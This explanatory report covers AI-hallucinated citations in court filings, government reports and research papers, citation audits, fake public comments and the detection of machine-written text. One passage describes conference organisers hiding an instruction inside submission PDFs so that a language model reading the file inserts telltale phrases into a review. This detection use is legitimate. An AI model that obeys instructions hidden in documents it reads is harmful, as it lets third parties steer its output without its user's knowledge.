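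Checking that a cited case exists is also inexpensive. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a free web page that opens the case a citation refers to. Its service for software developers checks every citation in a document against the more than 18 million in its database. If a case isn't there, the lawyer can search Westlaw and Lexis, and then ask the court that supposedly decided it. Unlike an editor, a court can also order the author to explain under threat of punishment.

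Research papers have no opposing party to check their citations. Yin (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that papers and preprints from 2025 contain about 147,000 hallucinated references, far more than all the courts have found.

The protection weakens when the other party has no lawyer or does not read closely. The judge must then check the citations, and judges have complained about this. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York who found five non-existent cases in one motion, wrote that he had to study the case law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural matter. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge on the Texas border, objected that one of the busiest courts in the country had few resources to spare for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

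### The cases nobody noticed

Charlotin's list includes only false citations that somebody caught and a judge then wrote about. The federal courts have no better count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) said in a letter to the Senate that it knew of such incidents "anecdotally" and did not track them nationally.

The software company Clio tried to calculate a rate from the list. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by 955 American entries and finds one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio warns that the true number is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also too large, since many lawsuits end before anyone files a legal argument with citations. A better estimate would require checking every citation in a random sample of briefs. Charlotin told Robert that he had concluded there are not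 "that many cases, all things considered".

A real case with a false description is harder to catch than an invented case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each type of error to the check that finds it. A lookup finds a fake citation. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated a decision, shows whether it has been overturned. Only a careful reading shows that a decision does not support the point it is cited for. Looking up 30 citations takes minutes with software, but reading 30 decisions at 20 minutes each would take ten hours.

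Errors seem to be shifting toward false quotations and misstatements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes these forms. If so, some of the fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures could be because fabrications have become harder to see. Products built for lawyers don't remove the risk. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search a database before answering still hallucinated in 17 to 33% of cases.

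Removing the fabrications that a lookup would catch can still leave inaccurate or unsupported claims in a filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the judge called it a cover-up.

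### False citations in judges' orders

In many American state courts, the judge asks the winning side to draft the order. In a Georgia divorce case, Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen the divorce because she had not been properly notified of it. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, a lawyer had apparently prepared the order. Shahid noticed the fake cases and raised them on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised Diana Lynch, the husband's lawyer.

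In a similar failure after a murder conviction, Georgia prosecutor Deborah Leslie filed a brief citing non-existent cases, and the trial court relied on it in denying Hannah Payne a new trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026), the state's supreme court vacated that order and barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months. In both cases, the trial judge was responsible for checking the text but adopted it without looking up the cited cases, and an appeal corrected the error. A losing party who cannot afford an appeal, or does not think to look for invented cases, would be left with the order.

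In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate (2025), the judge who issued the Mississippi order, explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". His office normally reviews every draft several times and checks its citations, but it published this one by mistake before doing either. Neals, the New Jersey judge, blamed a law student intern who had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers.

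Lawyers in the two cases found the errors within weeks, and both judges withdrew the orders. Henry Wingate's staff now print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, and a second clerk reviews each draft independently. Julien Neals, whose intern had broken an unwritten ban on AI, put the ban in writing and added further levels of review. Printing the cases is the better safeguard, because a clerk will not find a fabricated case in Westlaw, while a ban works only if staff obey it.

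### Fines and certificates

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon case, the court permanently dismissed the claims and made the lawyers pay about $110,000 in penalties and fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* lists other large penalties from early 2026. An appeals court made two lawyers pay $15,000 each plus the other side's costs, and a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000.

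These are exceptions. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, only 158 recorded a sum of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000. Langham's figures show penalties becoming less common, although she writes that judges have run out of patience. Courts imposed a monetary penalty in 19% of the American decisions in 2025 and in 9% of those in the first seven months of 2026. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 decisions only ordered a lawyer to explain, and a penalty may have followed, but late penalties seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

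It is hard to tell whether penalties deter anyone. Cases rose steeply as fines rose, but lawyers' use of AI rose too. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI in any year, so nobody can say whether the share with false citations rose or fell. Cases later fell, but by then fines were higher and models were better, so the fall does not show whether penalties worked.

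Comparing lawyers with everyone else gives a rough test of whether penalties have made lawyers more careful. Fines and suspensions threaten lawyers much more than people who appear in court once in their lives, so if penalties had worked, lawyers' share of the American cases should have dropped. It barely changed, from 40% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. The test assumes that both groups took up AI at a similar pace, and they may not have.

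Penalties deter only people who know they are taking a risk, and Schwartz did not think he was taking one. Ignorance of the risk becomes a weaker excuse each year, at least for lawyers. Penalties may do more to improve how lawyers behave after the mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and told her she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A lawyer who expects leniency for admitting a mistake has a reason to withdraw a false citation quickly, which saves the court time.

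Many courts have also asked people to certify that their citations are real. Ontario requires this for written arguments. Florida's supreme court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose when they have used AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate but decided against it.

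A certificate has the same weakness as Undark's tick box, since anyone can sign it. Lawyers in US federal courts already vouch for the legal basis of every document by signing it. Macintosh Zheng adds that a person without legal training who trusts a chatbot will sign in good faith. A certificate can at most remind people to check, and nobody seems to have compared courts that require certificates with courts that don't.

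Some judges ask for more. A federal court in Montana ordered a man without a lawyer to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. A party can defeat this evidence check with forged copies, as happened in *Mata*, but most people who file false citations are careless or misled, and they would discover the problem when they went to fetch the copy. A court could also look up the citations in each document before a judge reads it. This would produce false alarms, because no free database holds every decision, and coverage of state courts is especially patchy. A clerk would have to ask the author about a missing case rather than treat it as proof of fabrication.

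### Reports that governments pay for

When consultants give a government department a long report, no opposing party gains by finding its mistakes. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review, written by Deloitte for about A$440,000, of the system that automatically penalises welfare claimants. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the review credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and told the press.

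Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's recommendations still stood. That may be true, but readers can no longer tell which parts of the argument were based on sources someone had read.

The department could have found the false references with a record check before it paid. This would have taken software a few minutes, or an official perhaps a day. Rudge spotted the fabrication without a record check because the report happened to credit an invented work to a real colleague at his university, whose research he knew.

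The following month The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found references to non-existent papers in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the province. A researcher whom the plan named as an author of one of these papers told reporters that it did not exist. Other firms have had the same problem, including KPMG in a report on AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*).

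### Letters from the public

Public agencies in the United States usually have to publish a planned rule and invite comments before they adopt it. Anyone may comment, and few agencies check commenters' identities.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. In a May 2021 report, New York Attorney General Letitia James found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, but mostly put people's names to comments without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under made-up names and addresses.

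None of this needed a language model. Producing comments in volume was already easy, as Simon and colleagues would point out, but varying them was hard. Before the repeal, the data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments made from a single template by swapping synonyms. Each comment looked ordinary alone, and the pattern showed only when Kao compared them all. A language model can write every letter from scratch, with a different tone and family story, and leave much less of a pattern to find. The Attorney General's investigators relied on the contractors' records rather than the wording, but a regulator with a deadline and no power to demand documents could not have obtained those records.

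An AI-powered platform sent Southern California's air-quality regulator letters about gas appliances, and staff contacted a small sample of the people named on them. According to press reports in 2026, at least three said they knew nothing about the letters. These denials show that some of the letters were false, but give little indication of how many. Other people may have agreed to let the platform write for them, in which case the letters expressed their real views in a machine's words. An official who contacts a supposed author should ask whether they agreed to send a letter on the subject, since someone who did may not recognise the text.

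The arguments in such letters keep their value, but many of the decision-makers, including most of the air regulator's board, are elected politicians who also want to know how many residents are upset. The number of letters used to indicate this because someone had taken the trouble to write each one. Campaign groups' form letters reduced that effort to a click, but a person still had to do it.

In an invented example, an official thinks opposition to a plan is equally likely to be broad or narrow. If it is broad, 20,000 letters are certain to arrive. If it is narrow, the chance of that many is 2%. When 20,000 letters arrive, the official can be 98% confident that opposition is broad. But if a company that dislikes the plan can buy letters, and this raises the chance of receiving 20,000 under narrow opposition to 60%, the same letters justify only about 63% confidence, up from 50% before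 any arrived. This loss of confidence doesn't require most of the letters to be false, only that they easily could be.

Fabricated letters hurt residents who did write, too. An official who has learned to doubt large piles of letters will discount genuine ones, and an opponent can call any inconvenient campaign fake. The official also loses details that only genuine letters contain, such as which streets the objectors live on or how many of them rent.

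Contacting a random sample of the named senders could restore some of this. If 5% of the letters carry the names of people who never agreed to them, 60 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one denial. Estimating the false share to within five percentage points takes about 400 answers. Answers are hard to get because many people ignore unexpected messages from government offices, and the agency would have to find each address independently of the letter.

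An agency that only wants to know how many people object could survey a random sample of residents instead. Surveying 1,000 people costs money, but no campaign can add names to the sample. A survey would not replace the letters, because it covers only objections the agency has already thought of.

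## Audits of references in published research

Charlotin's list includes only caught cases, so it cannot show what share of legal briefs contain a false citation. An audit can measure such a share. The auditor checks the references in every paper that a conference or journal accepted over some period, then calculates the percentage of papers with a false reference. Published research suits this method because papers are easy to download and each ends with a list of works whose existence can be checked.

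An audit of accepted papers can measure how many fabricated references reviewers and editors missed, but not how many they caught. Its result also depends on how well the auditor can distinguish invented works from real ones that are hard to find.

### How software checks a reference list

The software first extracts the reference list from each paper, usually from a PDF file, and splits every entry into title, authors, year and place of publication. It then searches for each title in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A title in a paper often differs slightly from the same title in a database, so the software scores how similar they are. One common score is

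similarity = 1 − *d* / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|),

where |*s*₁| and |*s*₂| are the lengths of the two titles, and *d* is the smallest number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, accepted a match at 0.9 or above, so a 60-character title could differ by up to six characters. Many tools then search the web for whatever the databases lack, and a person looks at the references that remain.

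Sakai and colleagues audited all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on the computer processing of language. The papers contained 741,656 references. The researchers considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, because both keep good records. Software could not match 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked these by hand. They counted a reference as false if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. By this standard 295 papers had a false reference, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms.

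Of the papers with one unmatched reference, 5% contained a false reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

### Where false alarms come from

An audit can mistake software errors for fabricated references. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, who teaches information systems in Turkey, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The software had read the references from PDF files, which sometimes lose the space between a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article) and the next word. It looked up the joined text as a DOI, found no match and recorded the reference as fabricated. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged as phantoms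 turned out to be a fabricated reference.

İlter then read the reference lists from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing. İlter judged the doubtful cases with help from an AI assistant but no second human reviewer, so a few verdicts may be wrong, but those errors could hardly bring the rate back near 17%.

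Gaps in the databases cause further errors. Stringhini and Blackburn's *Is This the Real Life?* (2026) describes Hallucinator, a free checker they built and used as programme chairs of two computer science conferences. It flagged 172 of the 2,649 references in 50 papers, and 65 of those flags were false alarms. In 32 cases the software had misread the PDF, and in 10 the work was real but missing from the databases. In the other 23 the author lists disagreed for innocent reasons, such as the paper crediting a company and the database crediting its staff.

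Checkers have wrongly flagged far more references in other documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had found 33 of the references to be false or faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Hallucinator flagged 28 of the 71 (39%), compared with about 2.6% in Stringhini and Blackburn's own run. Three documents are too few to show which figure is typical.

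Even at a 2.6% error rate, about two-thirds of honest papers with 40 references would get at least one flag if the errors fell at random. In practice errors cluster in files that the software reads badly, so fewer papers would be affected, but a conference that rejected every flagged paper would still punish many careful authors.

A person checking a flagged reference can also be misled, because some invented works now have entries in search engines. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, and another paper had cited it. Stringhini and Blackburn traced similar entries to machine-written papers on arXiv that Google Scholar had indexed. A search engine entry is therefore weak evidence that a work exists, and the checker needs to find the work itself.

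### The false references at NeurIPS 2025

The audit that drew the most attention came from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells an AI-text detector and a reference checker. It scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where an accepted paper counts for as much as a journal article in other sciences. At least three reviewers had read each paper. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 hallucinated references and gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Either figure is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

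Some of the references should have looked odd to anyone who read them. Two listed their authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and one credited a real paper to John Doe and Jane Smith. Another combined the title of a well-known paper on predicting clicks with the authors, year and conference of a different well-known paper, which is much harder to notice.

GPTZero had a commercial interest in reporting a large number of false references. ICLR, another big machine-learning conference, had already hired the company to check submissions, as Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. But a member of the company's staff confirmed each flag, and an independent recheck suggests that the company undercounted. Stringhini and Blackburn ran their tool, Hallucinator, on 50 papers from GPTZero's list. It flagged 71 of the company's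 100 references again and missed three because it misread the titles. The papers' authors had already corrected the other 26. Hallucinator also found 36 false references that the company had not listed. The recheck covered only papers that GPTZero had already flagged, so it does not show how many other papers with false references the company missed.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. In 66, every detail was invented. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as a genuine title with the wrong authors. In four, the main fault was a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible title under the name of someone who had written similar work. Ansari also recorded misdirected identifiers as a secondary fault in 29 other references. A reviewer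 who clicked on one of these links would have found a real paper, though not the one cited.

Ansari's main claim is that all 100 references combined several kinds of deception, which would explain why they fooled reviewers. Much of this result comes from the method, because Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. One person did all the sorting, mostly from GPTZero's notes. The count of references per paper is more reliable. Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two, and one had 13. So most of the affected authors either had not taken a whole reference list from a language model, or had done so and the other references happened to be accurate.

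### Why the audits disagree

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker to check accepted papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML and the computer-security conference USENIX Security. Roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. GPTZero's share was less than a quarter of that, although it counted any paper with at least one false reference.

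| Audit | Papers | What counted as false | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | A reference that staff confirmed as hallucinated | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | No such work, or a largely wrong author list | About 5%, with two or more |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | No such work, or two key details wrong | 2.6% |
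| İlter | 50 surveys on language models | No such work by those authors | 8% |

GPTZero's list probably accounts for part of the gap between the first two rows. The company wrote that it had discovered hundreds of hallucinated references but published exactly 100, so the list looks more like a selection than a full count. RefChecker may also have counted too many. Russinovich and colleagues call the references "likely" hallucinated, and the tool flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. Requiring two flags in a paper helps less than one might expect. When Sakai and colleagues checked papers with exactly two unmatched references, only 14% contained a false one. But RefChecker searches the web again for doubtful cases, which should remove many such errors.

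Results also depend on what an audit counts as an invalid reference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass, whereas RefChecker would catch it. It found only 11 papers with an invalid reference at USENIX Security in all six years. One in twenty of the 2025 papers alone would probably be more than 11.

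Xu and colleagues also show that untraceable citations were appearing before language models were common. About 0.9% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.6% in 2025. More than half of the 2025 rate could therefore be the usual level of human error. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website offered it for copying. Auditors who check only recent papers, with no earlier period for comparison, will attribute such mistakes to machines.

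İlter's per-paper rate is the highest in the table because surveys cite so many references. The 50 surveys averaged about 186 each, while the median paper in the audit by Sakai and colleagues had 39. A fabrication rate of 0.14% per reference was enough to affect four of the 50 surveys. The sample is also small, and two papers accounted for 11 of the 13 fabrications.

Sakai and colleagues found false references in 0.3% of the 2024 papers and 2.6% of the 2025 papers. The rate had reached 3.7% by EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences. The problem has spread to less technical fields, such as research on teaching computer science, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of the papers were affected. Most of the references that had looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary mistakes or variants.

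### Two estimates for the same medical papers

Biomedical rates look much lower. Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million papers and counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

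These papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Yin sampled the same archive and estimated that 0.27% of the references in papers from August 2025 were hallucinated. The average paper in the sample had about 51 references, so this would mean nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is more than 25 times the rate in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, which Aaron Tay, a data librarian in Singapore, reports was 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

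The estimates differ because their methods err in opposite directions. Topaz and colleagues examined only references with an identifier, and counted one as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and no major database held the title. Requiring an identifier excluded roughly 28 million of the 125.6 million references. Fabricated references are probably overrepresented among those, since a work that does not exist has no genuine identifier. Practical Neurology points out that the team checked how many of its flagged references were actually fabricated but not how many fabricated ones it missed. The team's count is therefore best read as a minimum.

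Yin estimated the number of hallucinated references in aggregate, without labeling any single reference as hallucinated. The study measured the share of titles with no database match before ChatGPT, when ordinary errors and gaps in the records explained them, and attributed the later rise to hallucination. The estimate would be too high if part of the rise had another cause, such as authors citing more work that the databases had not yet indexed. Yin removed non-academic sources and searched Google Scholar for the rest, so other causes probably explain only part of the rise. The share of unmatched references was also higher in fields and papers where language models seem to have done more of the writing, which supports Yin's interpretation.

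### Why expert reviewers missed them

Reviewers are meant to judge whether a paper's method and argument are sound, and few of them look up its references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The 30 had volunteered to answer a questionnaire about citations, so reviewers in general may well be less careful. Of all 94 valid respondents, 86 thought authors were primarily responsible for citation accuracy.

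NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to the conference's board. The instruction may have helped, but following it carefully would have meant looking up most of each reference list. Suppose that one reference in a list of 40 is false. A reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. If three reviewers each do this, there is a 33% chance that at least one finds it. Reviewers had little time for this, since NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier.

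Even experts cannot always spot a false reference easily. Christopher Rudge caught Deloitte's false reference because he knew the supposed author's work. But at a conference that Stringhini and Blackburn ran, a submission credited a false reference to another programme chair. It resembled one of that chair's real papers so closely that the chair had to check their own publication list to be sure.

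Reviewers catch some false references, and an audit of accepted papers cannot count those. The organisers of ACL 2026 say reviewers found many. Sakai and colleagues also saw signs of filtering, because papers with unmatched references were more common among submissions than among accepted papers, but reviewers may have rejected those papers for other faults. Journal checks appear weak. Yin followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from the preprint archive bioRxiv to journal publication, and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions.

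### Reviews written by machines

Some reviewers had a language model write their reviews. In a November 2025 analysis that Stringhini and Blackburn cite, the company Pangram classified 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR as AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector it used, and the true share may be higher or lower, but it seems unlikely that machine-written reviews were rare.

The organisers of ICML 2026 caught reviews written with language models without judging their style. They hid an instruction in the PDF of each submission, where a person would not see it but a language model would read it, telling the model to include particular phrases in its review. If those phrases appeared in a review by someone who had agreed not to use a language model, the organisers had strong evidence that the reviewer had broken the agreement. They rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by such reviewers.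 The method catches only people who upload the file and keep the model's wording, so it gives a minimum count of violations.

A model that reviews a paper without searching any database cannot detect a false reference. It may also add false references of its own, since reviews cite earlier work too.

### Does a false reference discredit the paper?

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that, even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". As an innocent example, it described an author who gives a language model a partial description of a real paper and asks it to format the reference. A sarcastic post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), treated the reply as an admission that the field does not take its own papers seriously.

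The board is right that a proof or an experiment can be sound whatever the bibliography contains. It is less clear how often the board's innocent explanation applies, since it requires a real paper behind the false reference. In Ansari's classification, 27 of the 100 references plainly mixed real details with invented ones, and 66 matched no real work. Some of the 66 may be garbled versions of something real, because GPTZero noted a similar article for several of them. İlter searched for the originals of 13 fabrications and traced nine to genuine works.

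Stringhini and Blackburn consider false references to be misconduct, whatever the cause. They ask how anyone can trust the rest of a paper if its authors did not check what they cited. They also object to letting authors simply correct the reference, because a claim that a language model wrote stays in the paper after the false reference is removed. Similarly, the lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law.

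Some evidence supports the suspicion that false references tend to occur in papers with other faults. Yin had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, yet the rate of hallucinated references in the rejected manuscripts was about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. This tendency appears across thousands of manuscripts, many of them poor enough to fail a light screening, so it is weaker evidence about a paper that has already convinced three experts. None of these audits tested the link directly by repeating the experiments in the affected papers.

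Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties because authors who copy a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager may never have used a language model, and because reviewers accepted their papers for other merits. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and ask for corrections afterwards. This seems fair to someone with one garbled entry, but it is hard to justify for the NeurIPS paper with 13 such entries.

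### What conferences and journals did

During final checks before the publication of ACL 2026 papers, software flagged suspicious references, and the organisers confirmed by hand that more than 100 accepted papers cited works that do not exist. The programme chairs rejected them all, although they knew that some authors might already have booked travel. They considered it a breach of ethics to cite an invented work, whether a person or a model had made it up. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The ACL 2026 proceedings include the study by Sakai and colleagues, which argues against penalising authors who cite nonexistent works.

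Other conferences check references before review, which saves reviewers' time and does less harm to authors. Stringhini and Blackburn rejected 8 of 408 submissions at a security conference in 2025 and 11 of about 300 at a conference on social media in 2026. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in the first round for its 2026 meeting. These rates, about 2% to 4%, are for submissions, so they are not comparable with the rates for accepted papers.

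Scanning papers for invalid references is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper, so scanning everything that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost a little over $200. Most of the work is in reviewing the flagged references. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to examine 2,530 flagged references, of which roughly 740 were invalid, but Stringhini and Blackburn reviewed 172 in minutes using ready-made links to the relevant searches. A conference could also pass most of this work to authors by asking them to explain each flag.

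When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. In one of the papers, 18 of 30 references were false. Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some of these references had reached systematic reviews, the summaries of evidence that doctors rely on.

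Editors can also be the source of faulty references. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece by its two editors and deputy editor on attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of the 31 references named articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details to verify the references and decided their answers did not address its concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

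## Experiments on telling fabricated text by reading or scanning it

A reviewer who does not look up the references can judge only from the manuscript, and an editor usually starts with only the pitch. Experiments can show how well such reading works because the researchers know where each text came from. Nearly all of these experiments have tested the ability to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and hardly any the ability to tell whether it was true.

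### What ordinary readers notice

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and some from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers, or telling them after each answer whether they were right, made hardly any difference.

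The participants agreed with each other more often than they would have by guessing, because they relied on the same misleading cues. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, but all three were more common in human writing. They took first-person speech and family stories as signs of a person, though these appeared about equally often in both kinds of text. Nonsense and repetition did help identify machine text, and a rule based on those two cues alone would have been right 58.8% of the time. When the researchers selected machine texts with the features people associated with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written.

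Those models predate ChatGPT, and current ones write much less nonsense. In most later studies, untrained readers still do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. They recognised 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a training programme that raised accuracy only to about 55%, and a poetry study in which readers did slightly worse than chance.

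Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news items on two scales, one for whether a machine wrote the item and one for whether the news was genuine. Ratings of human and machine items overlapped almost completely on both. The comparison is weak because about 98% of the items came from language models (none newer than GPT-4o), which leaves perhaps 50 judgements of human writing. The paper also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 items, as tired participants increasingly answered "fake". But its total of 2,318 judgements, about two per person, contradicts its statement that everyone judged at least five.

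Writers also adapt when they expect a check. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of AI-assisted texts, one by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The effect is small, but announcing a reading check may make the check slightly less useful.

### Readers who use chatbots every day

People who often use chatbots for writing are far better at spotting machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave freelancers 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o to the same headlines. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the machine articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as machine-written. Four people who rarely used chatbots, or never for writing, caught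 57% and mislabeled about 52%, yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

Those five went on to judge 240 more articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had disguised. The majority verdict was wrong on one article in 300. Individuals were less dependable. One caught every Claude article, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly accused 30% of the human articles in one round. The result shows that some readers can learn to recognise machine prose, but with only five people and models from 2024, it doesn't show how well they would do now.

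In their explanations, the skilled readers most often mentioned vocabulary, then sentence structure. They cited quotations in 22% of explanations, noticing that in machine-written articles every expert spoke in the same formal voice as the author. An editor could look for that sameness in a pitch like Victoria Goldiee's. Other cues go out of date. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people.

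Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article. At that rate, having five people read each of 200 pitches would cost $2,000, which a small magazine is unlikely to pay.

### How AI-text detectors work

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, divide detectors into three families. The oldest measures how predictable a text is to a language model. One such measure is perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of *n* tokens after reading the ones before it, then

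perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ).

If every token in a text had a one in ten chance of coming next, the text has a perplexity of 10. Machine text tends to score low because a model mostly picks likely tokens. The second family also uses these probabilities but refines the comparison, for instance by comparing one model's probabilities with another's.

The third family consists of classifiers, neural networks trained on large labelled collections to separate the two kinds of text. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for Pangram, describe how their company reduces false accusations. It runs the classifier on a large amount of human writing, collects the texts wrongly flagged, has a language model write a counterpart to each, and retrains the classifier on both.

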